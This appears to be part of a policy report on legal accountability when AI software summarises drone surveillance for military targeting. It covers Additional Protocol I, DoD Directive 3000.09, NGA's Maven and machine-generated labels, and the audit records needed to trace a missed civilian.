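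### Which laws of war apply

The main treaty on attacks in wars between states is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel didn't sign. Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory, still binds these three states. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that the duty to verify targets is part of customary law.

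Article 57 of the protocol sets out that duty. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target isn't military, they must call off the attack.

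These duties fall on people, so they still apply when software only informs the decision. Suppose an officer is considering an attack on the invented farm from the first section after reading that two men carried long objects inside. The officer has to check whether the men are fighters and whether anyone else is in the house. A summary that omits the two children makes it harder for the officer to take the required precautions and weigh the harm, even if every sentence in it is true.

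How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with an hour to decide can have someone watch the recording, but one whose troops are under fire may not be able to.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, a broader term than "attacks". Lawyers could reasonably argue that military operations include the surveillance used to prepare an attack. On that reading, a commander who chose a summary tool without asking how often it misses civilians might have neglected this duty before anyone picked a target.

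Under Article 50, forces must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Britain declared that this applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

Both versions work only if the person who decides knows about the doubt. Software can remove that doubt from a summary, as when "a long object, possibly a tool" became "an armed man". This can affect whether a person gets the law's protection.

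Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. A narrow reading excludes analysis software because it can't injure anyone by itself. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review software that supports decisions on attack, because it influences how forces fight. Reviewers could check whether a summary tool keeps expressions of doubt and how often it misses children. They would have to repeat the review whenever the model changed, though, and that could happen often, since some US troops have already tried a tool for training new detection models within hours.

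### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. Military departments must arrange legal reviews, train operators and watch for changes that require new tests. These requirements would also make sense for a summary tool, but the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems".

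The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon complicates the exclusion, because it includes software for "cuing potential targets to operators" when an operator still chooses the targets. The directive therefore applies to a detector in the controls of an armed drone that draws boxes on the crew's screen. It apparently doesn't apply when the same detector draws the same boxes on the same video at an analysis centre, for analysts who then report to the crew by text chat. If the detector misses a child, the consequences could be the same in both places.

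A lawyer might argue that the analysis centre falls under the weapons rules because it is part of the weapon's supporting equipment. That would be hard to establish, since the drone can fire without the centre. Even if the argument succeeded, the strictest controls wouldn't apply, because semi-autonomous weapons need testing and legal review but not the special approval that senior officials must give most autonomous ones.

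CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal makes sense for the Maven Smart System, where a few clicks can turn a detection into a proposed strike. It is harder to apply to a search tool that an analyst uses to study a month of archived video, although a report from that search could also contribute to an attack.

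The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without making it public. The memorandum doesn't settle who answers for a mistaken strike. Its accountability section makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties.

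A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff would deal with the risks such systems pose to civilians. The 2023 text was written for weapons, so to answer fully, the Pentagon would have to extend it or explain which other rules cover recommendations.

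Another policy, the US military's targeting doctrine, does cover them. It was revised in April 2026 and is unpublished, but Bloomberg described it in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for following the law of war, regardless of any automated tool they use. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also anticipates future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any.

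This doctrine makes clear who is formally responsible. It doesn't establish whether that person had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

### When approval is control in name only

The argument that nobody may really answer for a misleading summary has five steps:

1. People answer for what they knew or could reasonably have found out.
2. A summary gives its reader no sign of what it left out.
3. A commander who sees only the summary may therefore be unable to learn a fact that would have changed the decision.
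4. The commander doesn't answer for failing to act on a fact that was out of reach.
5. The commander's approval is then control in name only, and unless somebody else answers for the omission, nobody does.

The first step has strong legal support. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for destroying towns and villages in northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. The tribunal judged him on the situation as it appeared to him and acquitted him of that charge, though it convicted him of others. Britain's 1998 declaration similarly states that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

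The second step is true of most summaries described so far, but software could avoid this by showing a timeline of the footage it didn't use.

The third step is the weakest. Someone who reads only the summary may not notice an omission, but may still have been able to find it by checking the video. An analyst could watch the hour of video from the farm in 15 minutes at four times normal speed, and would probably notice two children in the yard for 90 seconds. If nobody was in danger and the officer had those 15 minutes, the officer could have learned about the children. The argument succeeds only when the reader lacked the time, the access or any reason to look.

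The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a "responsibility gap" opens when neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict what it will do. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* quotes a critic of Maven who said that further automation of targeted killing "will only make it less accountable". In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the Red Cross said that people must keep making the judgments the law requires, and that software should inform them at a speed that still lets them exercise judgment. It doesn't claim that a responsibility gap is inevitable.

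The researcher Madeleine Elish has described the opposite danger, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An inquiry could make either mistake about the farm. It might excuse the officer because the children weren't in the summary, or punish the officer because doctrine makes commanders responsible. Either way, it could end without asking who had set up the software.

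### Replies to the argument

One reply is that commanders have always relied on staff summaries. A general can't read every report, and nobody thinks this makes the general's orders meaningless. Human summaries also leave things out, as when an analyst types a few words about an hour of video into a chat room. So relying on a summary isn't enough to remove responsibility.

But the comparison holds only in part. A commander can ask a staff officer what the report left out, and the officer may remember the children without having been told to look for them. The officer also has legal duties and can be punished for failing in them. Software has no such duties and can't be punished, and one bad setting can produce the same omission in every unit that uses it. But software is easier to test in bulk. A unit can run 300 planted clips through a detector overnight, which would be hard to do with an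 officer. A commander who relies on software therefore needs test results to provide some of the information that questioning a staff officer would.

Another reply is that the footage remains available. Google's phrase "human review" suggests this, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the footage helps only if readers can open it rather than receiving only text, have time to watch it, and aren't so convinced by a coherent summary that they see no reason to check.

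Speed makes this worse. Suppose a headquarters approves ten attacks a day, each based on a summary of four hours of video. Five analysts on eight-hour shifts could watch all 40 hours. If the software allows the headquarters to approve 100 attacks a day, watching all the video would take 50 analysts. An officer with five analysts could truthfully say that checking everything wasn't feasible. The commander who chose to approve 100 attacks a day with five analysts couldn't use that excuse, because that choice made checking everything impossible.

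The people who chose, tuned or tested the software can also be held responsible. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, quoted in the directive, make its personnel responsible for development and deployment as well as use. This is the best answer to the fifth step, because the commander's ignorance then becomes a reason to examine other people's decisions. For example, a tester who approved a detector for infrared video without trying it on any could fairly be asked why.

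Responsibility is hard to assign when several reasonable decisions together produce a bad result. Analysts complain about false alarms, a developer makes the detector stricter, a supervisor shortens the reel, and an officer trusts it because it has been right all month. None of them intends harm or knows about the children. Criminal law is poorly suited to such a case, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Military discipline can punish carelessness, but someone has to show whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

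A state can be held responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for serious violations committed by autonomous weapons, even if no person is guilty. The same idea would suit violations that result from misleading summaries. Compensation would help the victims' families, but the military would still have to find out which setting to change.

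The argument shows that a signature on an approval form is poor evidence of control unless the person who signed could check the footage or knew how often the software missed things. It doesn't show that nobody is responsible for the decision.

### Records that could identify the cause

Suppose a strike hits the farm and kills the children, and an investigator wants to know why the summary didn't mention them. The omission could have several causes, each involving different people.

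| What happened | Record that would show it | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model never detected the children | Model version, saved footage | Developers and testers |
| It detected them with a score of 0.28, below the threshold of 0.3 | Threshold, discarded detections | Whoever set the threshold |
| The analyst had asked only for vehicles | Query | The analyst, or whoever set the task |
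| The clip scored well but didn't fit in the reel | Segment scores, review budget | Whoever set the budget |
| The clip was in the reel but nobody opened it | Access log | The analyst or officer |

Without these records, an investigator can't tell the five causes apart and sees only that the software missed the children. The investigator also needs the exact summary the officer saw. Some language models produce different wording each time they run, so a new summary of the same video might mention the children and wrongly suggest that the officer had ignored them.

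It is easy to lose track of model versions. NGA's former director Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the number of Maven models had grown greatly because the agency can tailor them to different situations. A record that an alert "came from Maven" would not identify which model produced it.

Most of these records, such as queries, scores and thresholds, are short text and numbers that take up little space. But a single video feed at five megabits a second fills 54 gigabytes a day, or about 20 terabytes a year. A unit that can't store it all might delete the footage its software rated unimportant, which is the worst choice for an investigation because it destroys the evidence of misses. It would be better to keep everything for a fixed period and to preserve in full any recording that contributes to an attack.

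The Pentagon's principles call for AI to be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This principle mainly concerns how people build and operate a tool, and doesn't mention keeping a log of each search or discarded clip. The Pentagon's rules for AI-written computer code are more specific. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It treats AI-written code as unverified and keeps developers fully accountable for it. The instruction doesn't cover image analysis, but it shows the department considers this kind of record-keeping practical. An equivalent rule for summaries would treat "armed man" as unverified until somebody had looked at the clip.

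### The "machine-generated" label

In 2025 NGA announced a label for intelligence that software had produced. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that a border around each such product carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said readers as senior as the president needed to know when software had produced the intelligence so they could ask further questions and understand the risk.

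According to Whitworth, the label shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed the product. The difference matters because a person may have studied an image carefully before software sent it out. Software generates the label from information about each product. NGA declined to publish the label's full wording or an example.

As Whitworth described it, the label warns readers about where the report came from. His account doesn't mention a model version, a miss rate or a link to unused footage, though the unpublished text may include them. A reader who sees the label can no longer claim to have believed that an analyst wrote the report, so it is more reasonable to expect that reader to ask questions. But if an officer asks what the software left out and nobody knows, the label has increased the officer's responsibility without giving the officer a way to meet it.

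It isn't clear whether the label covers drone video. US law defines geospatial intelligence broadly enough to include imagery from unmanned aircraft, and NGA's models process full-motion video, so a finished NGA report based on such video could qualify. A box on an Air Force analyst's live screen probably wouldn't, because it isn't a finished NGA product. The label could also disappear when somebody types the report's main sentence into a chat room, so the words "machine-generated" would need to appear in the sentence as well as in the border.

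Whitworth also said that people may need to double-check a model's work in targeting, warnings and safety of navigation. The list is sensible, but it assumes the analyst knows that an image will contribute to targeting. A sentence about a pickup at a gate may be written during routine surveillance and used two days later to help justify a strike.

### Accreditation and inspection

Accreditation could give commanders the test results they need. In 2024 NGA announced a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence against a common standard. In principle, a tester would examine one version of a model on a specific kind of imagery and approve it for a specific use. For drone video, a useful certificate would give separate miss rates for people and vehicles, in daylight and infrared, at stated heights and thresholds.

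A certificate would also need to lapse when these conditions changed. If a unit set a stricter threshold, for instance, it would be using a tool that nobody had tested, even though the model itself was certified.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered Pentagon and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). White House officials were to review the methods before any publication. Common methods could make results from different offices comparable, but they wouldn't show whether anyone had tested a particular model on footage like that of the unit using it.

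Recent evidence suggests that Pentagon teams don't always follow existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Its October 2026 findings appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February.

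The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it doesn't show that 40 per cent of Pentagon AI ignores the principles. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for drone video, because detectors can lose accuracy as conditions change. The principles come from a memo, which has less force than a formal department instruction. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* judged that the Biden administration's rules on AI risk had been inadequate and might become weaker under Trump.

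The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven directly, but the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified. Its public entry lists no questioned costs and one recommendation, which is also classified, still open and not marked as significant. These details reveal very little about accuracy, because the evaluation might have covered staffing or data links without testing a model. The single recommendation could mean that the evaluators found few problems, or that they combined several into one.

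### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the law, the 2023 directive and the published results of the accountability office's survey, but not the current targeting doctrine, although it isn't classified. According to Bloomberg, the newest public edition dates from 2018. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon had said little about its reviews, even for weapons that clearly fall under the directive. Nearly three years later, the outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

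Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who learned that a detector misses 80 per cent of tanks under nets would use more nets. But the military could publish much more than it does without helping an enemy hide, such as how long it keeps discarded footage, whether it logs thresholds, and whether analysts must open the video before a report can support a strike.

After a strike, journalists and human-rights groups can often use photographs, satellite images and witness accounts to establish who died and what the building was. They can show that the attackers were wrong about the target, but not whether a person or a program made the first mistake. To find that out, they would need the summary the officer saw, the settings that produced it and the footage it left out, and the military that carried out the strike holds all three.
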